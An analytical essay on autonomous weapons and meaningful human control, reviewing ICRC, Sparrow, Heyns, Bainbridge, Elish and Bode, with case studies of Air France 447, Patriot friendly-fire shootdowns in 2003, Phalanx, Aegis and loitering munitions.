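Nobody says that artillery removes the human, though gunners have long fired at places they cannot see. A gunner still knows where the shell will land and roughly when. If scouts have been watching a crossroads, the officer can judge whether to shell it now, even without knowing which enemy soldiers are there. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow described an American project for a munition that would search about 33 square miles for missile launchers and other military targets. To make a comparable judgement, the officer who launched it would need to know about everything in that area that its software might identify as a launcher.

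This is a difference of degree, and the older weapon does not always have the advantage. A cruise missile that flies for an hour towards a fixed building relies on information that is an hour old. An autonomous weapon that searches one stretch of road for five minutes may rely on fresher information. The ICRC's reasoning is therefore an objection to any weapon that allows a lot to happen between activation and impact, and autonomy is only one possible cause of that.

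Defenders of autonomous weapons can ask what is new about them, since armies have used mines for generations and a mine has no operator when it explodes. The ICRC replies that states restricted mines because they go off without human intervention, no matter who triggers them. In 1907 states agreed that contact mines at sea must become harmless once their users lose control of them. They agreed on rules for landmines in 1980, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live. Most states decided that these rules were not enough, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel landmines.

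The history of mines is good evidence that weapons without operators can cause grave harm and that states can agree to limit them, but it is weaker evidence for a general ban on such weapons. The 1997 treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ICRC, in its account of the treaty, stresses the harm to civilians more than any principle about who should decide. Heyns, though, wrote in his UN report that unease about giving machines power over life and death was among the reasons for the mine ban.

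The reply that commanders always act on forecasts is also partly right. The law forbids attacks whose *expected* civilian harm is excessive, so a commander who made a reasonable forecast has not broken that rule just because the forecast was wrong. But the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance are not enough of a precaution on their own. A gun crew can stop after the first shell if a school bus appears, but a commander cannot stop a weapon that has no radio link. The law may require the commander to choose a different weapon that lets someone intervene, if using it is feasible.

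The limits that the ICRC wants in a treaty are meant to make forecasting possible again:

- **Type of target.** A warship or a military radar is likely to remain a lawful target between activation and strike. A hotel is a lawful target only under certain conditions, such as while troops are staying in it, and a truck that soldiers borrowed this morning may be carrying refugees by evening.
- **Area and duration.** A smaller area contains fewer objects that could set the weapon off, and a shorter period leaves less time for civilians to arrive.
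- **Situation.** If no civilians are present, a mistake is less likely to kill one.

Armed forces already observe most of these limits, with mines as the main exception. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

The limits work much better for objects than for people. A soldier, unlike a radar, can surrender within seconds of a weapon's activation, so even with a very short time limit the weapon could attack someone who has surrendered. Keeping civilians away doesn't prevent this, because the person at risk is a soldier. This is a good reason for the ICRC to want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people while accepting some that target equipment.

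### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Sparrow asks who is to blame when an autonomous weapon does something terrible. He imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument goes roughly as follows:

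1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least respect that an army owes its enemies.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for the bombing unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it may do things that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
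3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it either, once the aircraft is autonomous enough, because orders then influence what it attacks without determining it.
4. The aircraft cannot answer for it, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would only change who was at risk.
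5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but understand too little to be blamed for what they do.

The claim about the commander is the most doubtful. Sparrow considers comparing the commander to an artillery officer, who accepts that a shell may go astray and answers for the result. He objects that "smart" weapons are supposed to be more reliable than shells. He concludes that their autonomy must include some real ability to choose otherwise, not just unpredictability, but he admits that the nature of this ability remains "somewhat mysterious".

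The argument is hard to sustain without an account of that ability. It seems fair to blame the officer for taking the risk if the officer launched the aircraft knowing that it was unpredictable. If the officer had good grounds to trust it, the deaths look more like an accident, and Sparrow allows that accidents happen in any war. He needs a case in which the officer is not responsible because the machine acted on its own aims, and he conceded that the weapons of 2007 were not like that.

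Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command solves the problem. The chain helps identify people who share the blame, but as with the face-matching drone, perhaps none of them could have foreseen the mistake. Criminal law also has its own tests for when a commander is liable.

Sparrow still has a point about the explanation victims' families would get. He thinks they are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and that person's reasons. An officer who launched a poorly understood weapon could explain why the risk seemed worth taking, but not why these soldiers were killed after they had surrendered, because no person had a reason for killing them.

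Sparrow accepts that having a human approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while. He expected armed forces to give up this practice eventually, because combat would become too fast for people and an enemy could jam the radio link. Mindell's reply to Singer applies here too, because such military pressure makes an outcome more likely but not inevitable.

### The argument from dignity

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon should not have the power to kill people, even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do and someone had agreed to take responsibility for all of them. His argument covers enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill as well as civilians.

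One of his reasons is that programming such a weapon means deciding in advance and in the abstract to kill people. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty. When a legislature orders death for everyone convicted of a certain crime, no judge can consider whether a particular prisoner should die. Courts and human rights bodies have widely condemned such laws for that reason, even where they accept that a judge may impose the same sentence after considering the case.

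Heyns also values the chance that a person will hold back. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, whereas a machine set to attack any lawful target would have shot it down.

Human Rights Watch takes a similar position in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), which bases its case on dignity as well as on the rights to life and to a remedy. Symons's *Banning killer robots* quotes Bonnie Docherty, a researcher at the organisation, as saying that algorithms would turn human lives into numbers and so reduce people to objects.

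*Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, objects that killing someone with a shell or a cruise missile is no more respectful than killing them with an autonomous weapon, and calls the supposed line between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Heyns admits that in modern war a target often has no real chance to appeal to an attacker's humanity, but says that the hope of mercy matters. That hope seems a weak basis for banning weapons that would replace artillery, since soldiers under shellfire have nobody to appeal to either. It is a better argument against machines that would replace infantry, who sometimes see an enemy's face and decide not to shoot.

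Heyns also accepts that a ban could lead to more deaths if the machines were more accurate than people. He replies that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives. But unlike a ban on torture, which protects the prisoner, a ban on autonomous weapons would leave enemy soldiers exposed to missiles that people fire, and civilians would suffer if those people aimed less accurately than machines. Heyns also worries that societies that leave killing to machines will lose their reluctance to go to war. *Crimes of Dispassion* likewise argues that autonomous killing dehumanises those who do it as well as those they kill. These effects could be serious, but they would take a long time to appear and would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

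### Which decision has to be human

Heyns does not object to every weapon that runs without an operator. He says a commander who sends a weapon where there are no civilians has already distinguished civilians from fighters, as has someone who loads a particular person's face into the software. His example is a weapon that enters a building to kill one enemy commander and spares the civilians inside. Human control might be sufficient there, because a person picked the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch.

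This is close to what Wood recommends, and the ICRC's limits on target, area and duration serve much the same purpose as the precautions his officer takes. They also agree on the basic facts: people choose the weapon's settings and launch it, and it may then strike a target that no one specifically picked.

McFarland and Wood disagree with the ICRC, Heyns and Asaro about which human decision matters. McFarland and Wood say it is the decision to set the rules and launch the weapon. The ICRC and Heyns say it is the judgement about a particular target, and that earlier decisions can replace it only if they leave little to chance. Asaro is stricter and wants a human determination in every case.

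This disagreement hardly matters for a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty stretch of sea, but it matters a great deal for McFarland's face-matching drone. Suppose the drone finds the right man within the hour, in the right district, and he is standing in a doorway holding his daughter. McFarland would say that people decided on this strike when they chose the man, the threshold and the district. The ICRC would say that people decided he was a lawful target, but nobody decided whether to fire while he was holding the child.

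## The view that the human stays but no longer decides

Another group of writers, mostly from psychology, anthropology and politics, doubts that putting a person at the console to approve or stop each strike would answer the concerns of the ICRC and Heyns. They accept that automation changes the human's role, but they think the new role is often impossible to perform well. The person who holds it may have little influence over what a weapon does and still take the blame when it kills the wrong people.

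### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this view goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong, without the practice that the easy parts of the job used to provide.

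Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. A skilled manual operator may be a beginner again after months of watching a computer run the plant. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to step in can't prepare this way, and the plant is probably already behaving strangely. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

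Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings was a classic way to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

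Bainbridge thought that operators could not do one part of their job, checking a computer's decisions as they happen, if the computer decided faster than a person could and took more factors into account. At most, the operator can judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to overrule it.

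The operator of the air-defence battery is in much the same position. For months the screen shows only routine flights, then the computer classes an object as a missile and the operator has about four seconds to object. Bainbridge allowed that frequent alarms keep operators experienced, so a crew under daily rocket attack would at least stay in practice. The problem is worst with systems that rarely need intervention, which is why she suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

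### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed to work. Control passed to the pilots, without the software protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the wings lost lift. They needed to push the nose down, but both had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft that pilots mainly monitor.

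The cockpit's design made things worse. Neither pilot could feel the other's control inputs, and at one stage one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it seemed wrong because it brought the readings back into range and restarted the warning. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

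French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback to its crew among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that engineers had divided control of the aircraft between pilots and software, while the rules still put responsibility on the pilot.

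On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court shifted the blame to Airbus and Air France, convicting both of corporate manslaughter and holding them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Airways, in *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, reports that the court thought dealing sooner with known risks, including the icing and inadequate pilot training, could have prevented the crash.

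The verdict supports Elish's reading of the crash, but it also shows that blame can shift after it is first assigned. That fits her expectation that crumple zones form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. But the correction took almost seventeen years and depended on flight recorders, a public investigation and a civilian court. The family of someone killed by a weapon in wartime may have none of these.

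### Agency spread across people and machines

Elish still treats the pilots and the autopilot as separate parties. Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, want the debate about weapons to focus on the whole arrangement of people, devices and working practices. They hold that agency, the capacity to choose and act, depends on how these parts fit together. An officer may be well able to refuse a strike after watching a street on video for ten minutes, but is much less able to refuse if the screen shows only a face in a red box, a score of 96 and a countdown.

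Weber and Suchman agree with Mindell that increasing automation is not inevitable, but they want to strengthen the case against automating weapons. Suchman (2016) treated situational awareness as a condition of lawful autonomous action, whether by people, machines or both together, in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for a UN meeting. A human operator who cannot tell from the screen who is in the street does not meet that condition.

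The account explains why a person's presence is such weak evidence of human control. But if agency belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines, it is harder to say who should answer for a death. The account is more useful if investigators use it to identify the people who designed the screen and set the countdown.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster. The software searches the sensor data and produces a list of "objects of interest", from which a soldier chooses. The soldier still decides what to shoot, but the software first selects what seems worth considering, and its list may omit, for example, a family sheltering behind one of the listed vehicles.

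Schwarz argues that people working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence. Drawing on Suchman's research, she adds that people are used to inferring each other's intentions from behaviour because they cannot observe them directly. They do the same with a computer and come to regard it as the expert and themselves as the novice.

The basis for a computer's output may be nothing like what its operators imagine. Schwarz cites an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to be on snow. A soldier who receives a dubious order from a commander may know that commander's prejudices and challenge the order, but a soldier using software may not know what to challenge, and the system may work too fast for the soldier to find out.

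Schwarz doubts that anyone could keep enough control to make a morally meaningful decision. Her evidence, which comes mostly from theory and from research on computers in general, supports a narrower conclusion. Her argument is strongest for systems that are both fast and opaque. Speed and opacity are smaller problems for an operator who watches live video of a tank for ten minutes before sending a loitering munition at it.

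### How practice lowers the standard

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, argues that armed forces change what counts as acceptable control by using their weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) define norms as standards of appropriateness and say that routine practice can set them without a treaty or public debate. They give the example of targeted killing, which some states came to see as acceptable once they had drones, a significant departure from earlier views.

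Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that air-defence operators may have only seconds to authorise fire, too little time to assess a target critically. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though people were at the console. Armed forces nevertheless kept using such systems, and giving a person a few seconds to authorise fire became a normal form of control. Bode warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision.

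The phrase "in the loop" is reassuring. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that it suggests direct human involvement, and that the White House uses it even in nuclear policy. That policy forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Practice doesn't always lower standards, however. The landmine ban came after long use, and Bode and Huelss themselves describe how states restricted chemical weapons after using them in war. Governments may also accept a few seconds of supervision for guns that shoot down missiles without accepting it for weapons that kill people. Bode's case would be stronger if governments cited their missile defences as a precedent for supervising weapons aimed at people just as briefly.

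Bode recommends that armed forces map where people have more influence over military decisions and where machines do, and then set rules for the cases that worry them. A large role for software may be tolerable in processing data but not in nominating targets. She also draws attention to earlier stages, such as preparing the data, which a rule about pressing the final button does not cover.

### Poor design or an impossible role

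Two essays published by the Pentagon's National Defense University share much of this diagnosis but argue that good design can preserve human judgement. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe operators who become supervisors as software ranks and filters more of their options. They add that commanders may judge the results of a strike through the same data systems that informed it, a problem the other writers mostly leave out. If software wrongly labels a house as a command post, it may later report that the strike destroyed a command post.

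In the second essay, Annett and Giordano write that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They propose outputs that operators can understand, decision logs that auditors can inspect, and compulsory human checkpoints when a situation crosses set thresholds of escalation. Commanders would involve people more in high-risk operations and allow more autonomy when time is short. This gives little guidance when the risk is high and time is also short, as when an unidentified aircraft approaches a warship near a civilian air route.

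Better interfaces would probably have helped the crew of Flight 447. A consistent stall warning and controls that moved together might have made the problem clear to them. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because they can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. She also said that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. This would be a serious drawback in a weapon that an armed force bought for its speed.

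Training has limits too. Simulators can preserve skills, but as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so instructors have to teach general strategies. Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome some of the mental habits she describes, but says frequent software updates could keep operators from forming a reliable picture of how the system behaves. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea and argue that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and design, can add to the problem they are supposed to reduce.

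Giving each supervisor fewer systems should help people who are overloaded. In experiments that Bainbridge reviewed, manual control was better for a single task, but an autopilot was better in a busy cockpit simulator. However, a supervisor watching one quiet battery may be too bored to notice a fault. The US Army also seems to be moving toward more systems per supervisor, since an official whom Bode quotes speaks of controlling several platforms at once.

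Defenders of automation can also point out that people make mistakes when no computer is involved. Elish agrees that highly automated aircraft have made air travel significantly safer. This is a good reason to keep the automation, but it doesn't show that the supervisor is in control. If an automated gun leads to fewer mistakes than its crew would make without it, the people who designed and tested it deserve most of the credit, and they should also bear much of the responsibility for the mistakes that remain.

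An armed force could test whether supervisors fail because their job is badly designed or because no one could do it. It could give each supervisor good displays, recent practice and only one weapon to supervise, then insert computer errors about as rarely as they occur in service, since an error every five minutes would keep people unrealistically alert. Testers would have to count both the errors and the correct engagements that supervisors stopped. Suppose the computer makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 engagements, and a supervisor stops half of the mistakes and 1 per cent of the correct engagements. About 100 of the supervisor's 105 or so interventions would be wrong, and a commander might well tell the supervisor to intervene less.

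If supervisors catch many more mistakes under better conditions without also stopping more correct engagements, the original job was badly designed. If they are still no more likely to stop a mistaken engagement than a correct one, they are not telling the two apart, and the role may be one that no one could fill. Service records alone cannot settle this, because a supervisor who never intervenes may have an excellent machine or may be approving everything.

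Some limits on human supervision are clear without an experiment. If it takes twenty seconds to check whether an aircraft is civilian and the gun fires within 4.5 seconds, training cannot make the check possible. A supervisor also cannot be expected to catch a sensor's mistake if the screen shows only what that sensor reported. Bainbridge thought that industrial failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

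## Whether a supervisor can intervene after activation

To stop a mistaken engagement, a person on the loop has to notice it, recognize that it is a mistake and get an order to the weapon before it hits. The first two steps take time, and the last needs a working link. If either the time or the link is missing, the human is effectively out of the loop, even if someone at the console is nominally supervising the weapon.

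### How much time there is

Warship crews have some of the tightest limits. An anti-ship missile can fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. The greatest distance, in kilometres, at which the radar can detect it is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The figure of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly around the Earth.

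For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 31 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, and its own interceptor missile averages 900 metres per second. The time left for a decision then depends on how far from the ship the crew wants to hit the incoming missile:

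| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first detection to impact | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Left for a decision, if the interceptor is to hit 10 km away | 38 seconds | None |
| Left for a decision, if the interceptor is to hit 5 km away | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |

To hit the faster missile 10 kilometres out, the ship would have to launch its interceptor before it had finished tracking the missile. The captain can gain time by letting the missile come closer, but may then have no second shot if the first misses. An enemy can also fire several missiles at once. If ten of the slower ones arrive together, there are 6 seconds for each instead of 60.

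A supervisor has only a few seconds partly because of which sensors the navy has chosen to buy and where it has put them. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 5,000 metres could detect the missile from about 300 kilometres, which would give the ship nearly 17 minutes at the slower speed and more than 5 at the faster. The radar would also have to pick out a small missile against the sea and send the track to the ship.

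### Phalanx and Aegis

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles that get past a ship's other defences. According to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for a Navy weapons laboratory, the Navy created such weapons for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The Navy's fact sheet on the gun, *MK 15* (U.S. Navy, 2021), lists the steps it performs automatically, from detecting a target to assessing whether the target has been destroyed. In manual mode, the gun recommends firing and waits for the operator. In automatic mode, it fires by itself, and the operator can only break off the engagement. If the gun opens fire when a missile is 2 kilometres away, the missile will reach the ship in less than 7 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 2 seconds at 900 metres per second.

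Aegis, the larger system of radars, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, also has several modes. In some, people carry out or approve the steps that lead to a launch. In the most automatic, sometimes called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets criteria the crew has set, unless someone stops it. Scharre (2018) counted at least 30 countries with similar supervised defensive weapons.

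The officer who turns on an automatic mode makes most of the decision to fire. This is easier to accept when the targeting criteria are narrow. Very little except an anti-ship missile crosses the open sea 5 metres up at close to the speed of sound, so a supervisor would seldom have a good reason to stop Phalanx from firing at one. But the Navy also lists aircraft among Phalanx's targets, and aircraft are easier to misidentify, so the officer has to know whether friendly or civilian aircraft might come near while the mode is on.

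The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper on how its personnel might work with autonomous systems, envisioned software taking over automatically in a few cases, such as when time is very short. It also warned that decision aids can slow people down, often without improving their accuracy as much as designers hoped. A screen that advises the supervisor may therefore save less time than intended.

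### The Tornado

The best-documented failures of a supervised weapon involve the Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with such systems. It describes a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which the operator is on the loop and has few chances to influence what the system does.

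Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where many aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for step-by-step human control, and the Army used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the experience made the Army complacent.

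Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, when the Patriot's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, got no answer, and fired in self-defence.

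Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. That fits the British account, in which the crew had about one minute to decide and then launched the missile. The human was in the loop and nominally had more control than a supervisor on the loop would have.

A minute might have been enough time for the Patriot crew to avoid firing on the Tornado. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused more on general types of threat than on Iraq's actual weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the radar and killed people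 near it.

The crew also had little information to check the computer's answer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The battery lacked the codes for one type of signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The Tornado's equipment for another type had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about.

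The classification rules were another cause. They were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its own base could fit them. The board wanted much narrower rules based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the rules of engagement and the planners who had chosen the aircraft's route without allowing for the Patriots. The people who wrote the rules and planned the route had influenced the shot before the crew saw anything on the screen.

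### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. In Hawley's account, a Patriot falsely reported a ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker but found one of the F/A-18s, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

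US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It found that one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and reported it to the command centre. The command centre made the same mistake, and then so did a second battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

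These accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. In Hawley's account, the officer gave an order without realising that it would release a missile. In Central Command's, people did decide to fire, but on evidence that seemed stronger than it was. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, offers a possible reason why both batteries made the same false report. When Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first.

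A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, so there was one more chance to intervene. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so, though Central Command said no discipline was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair because the board was judging the evidence with hindsight. The officer would also have struggled to abort a shot in time if he had not expected one.

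### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it protected, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days. The board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and thought it suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

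Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on only eleven targets, two of which were friendly. A crew that had just received an order or a recommendation to fire therefore had good reason to doubt it, even though the computer was almost always right about aircraft. The sample is small and leaves out mistakes that did not end in a launch. In one of these, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and destroyed it.

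The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted fixes for the identification equipment, which had failed in many exercises. It called for better links between air-defence units, noting that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

Hawley led the Army's study of why operators had not been more vigilant, and traced the problem to decisions people had made years earlier. Designers had automated the functions they could and left the rest to the crew without checking whether a crew could perform them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. Crews had gradually gone from operating the system to supervising it, while their training still consisted largely of routine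 drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

These findings support much of what Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants twenty years earlier. Hawley concludes that automation moves operators into supervisory work rather than removing them, and that people are very poor at such work. He also says that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. His research therefore supports the view that the human's role changes, but also the more sceptical view that the person who remains may decide very little.

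### Whether more control would have helped

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators could have done much to prevent the shootdowns, because the identification problems left them little time or information to override the system. It puts more weight on involving operators early in software design. The paper seems right that they lacked information, but the British board found that the computer would probably have corrected itself, which suggests that the crew that shot down the Tornado had enough time to avoid the mistake. They had no reason to wait. An instruction to wait for a second classification when a target showed no sign of attacking anyone else might have saved the aircraft, though waiting would have put the battery at some risk.

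After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force restored control more bluntly by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, so the order practically took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The restriction gave people control over Patriot but made it much less useful against the missiles it was there to stop.

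Scharre makes the best case for keeping a supervisor. He argues that people failed to prevent the two shootdowns but stopped the mistakes from spreading, because they could see that something was wrong and take control. A Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This can't be tested, but the danger was real, since Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

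The evidence fits his argument best between engagements, when commanders had hours or days to react instead of seconds. The standby order, their first remedy, was meant to add a human decision, but in Hawley's account it produced an ambiguous command that led to the second shootdown.

A supervisor's veto also doesn't help when the machine fails to detect a threat properly. In February 1991, a timing error in a Patriot's software made the system lose track of an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists already knew of the error and had written a correction. Those deciding how urgently to install it were in the best position to intervene.

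### Losing the link

Even with enough time, a supervisor cannot intervene without a link to the weapon. Most drones still depend on a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS lists enemy jamming, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as things that can break it.

The formula for the ship's radar gives a rough idea of the last of these. If an operator's antenna stands 5 metres high and the target is 20 kilometres away across flat ground, the direct path to the drone is lost when it descends below about 7 metres. Hills, trees and buildings usually block the path sooner. The link is therefore most likely to fail at the end of an attack, when the operator has a last chance to notice a child beside the vehicle and turn the drone away.

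Terminal guidance lets a small attack drone continue its attack after losing its link to the operator. The operator finds a vehicle on the video and marks it, and software then keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone into it, even if the picture freezes. Such aids are now common in Ukraine, where CSIS describes software that recognises targets or helps with navigation as routine. As with the early Switchblade 600, the operator cannot call off the attack once the link has failed.

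Losing the ability to intervene after launch is not new. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces American fire-and-forget weapons to the 1940s, including a radar-guided glide bomb that the Navy used against ships in 1945. Some later munitions release smaller ones over a group of targets chosen by an operator, and each smaller munition picks a target within that group. If a Ukrainian drone only follows the vehicle its operator marked, the operator has more say over the target than with those munitions.

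It is less clear how many drones go further. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that apply force without human approval in the final stage. These reports could mean that the drone completes an attack on a vehicle someone has already marked, or that it picks the vehicle itself after losing contact. In the first case, a person has still chosen the target. In the second, the operator has chosen only the area and the kind of vehicle, and the first thing the software finds may be a burnt-out tank, a captured one or a farmer's tractor.

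### Weapons that search alone

The Israeli Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, has never needed a data link to its crew. The crew programs a search area and launches the Harpy from the ground. It circles for hours, and when it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, it dives on the source. The crew decides where it will search, for how long and for what sort of radar, but doesn't need to know that a particular radar exists.

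A radar is likely to remain a lawful target, as the ICRC points out, but its surroundings may change. An air-defence unit may park its radar beside a block of flats after the Harpy is launched, and nobody will look at the flats before the Harpy dives.

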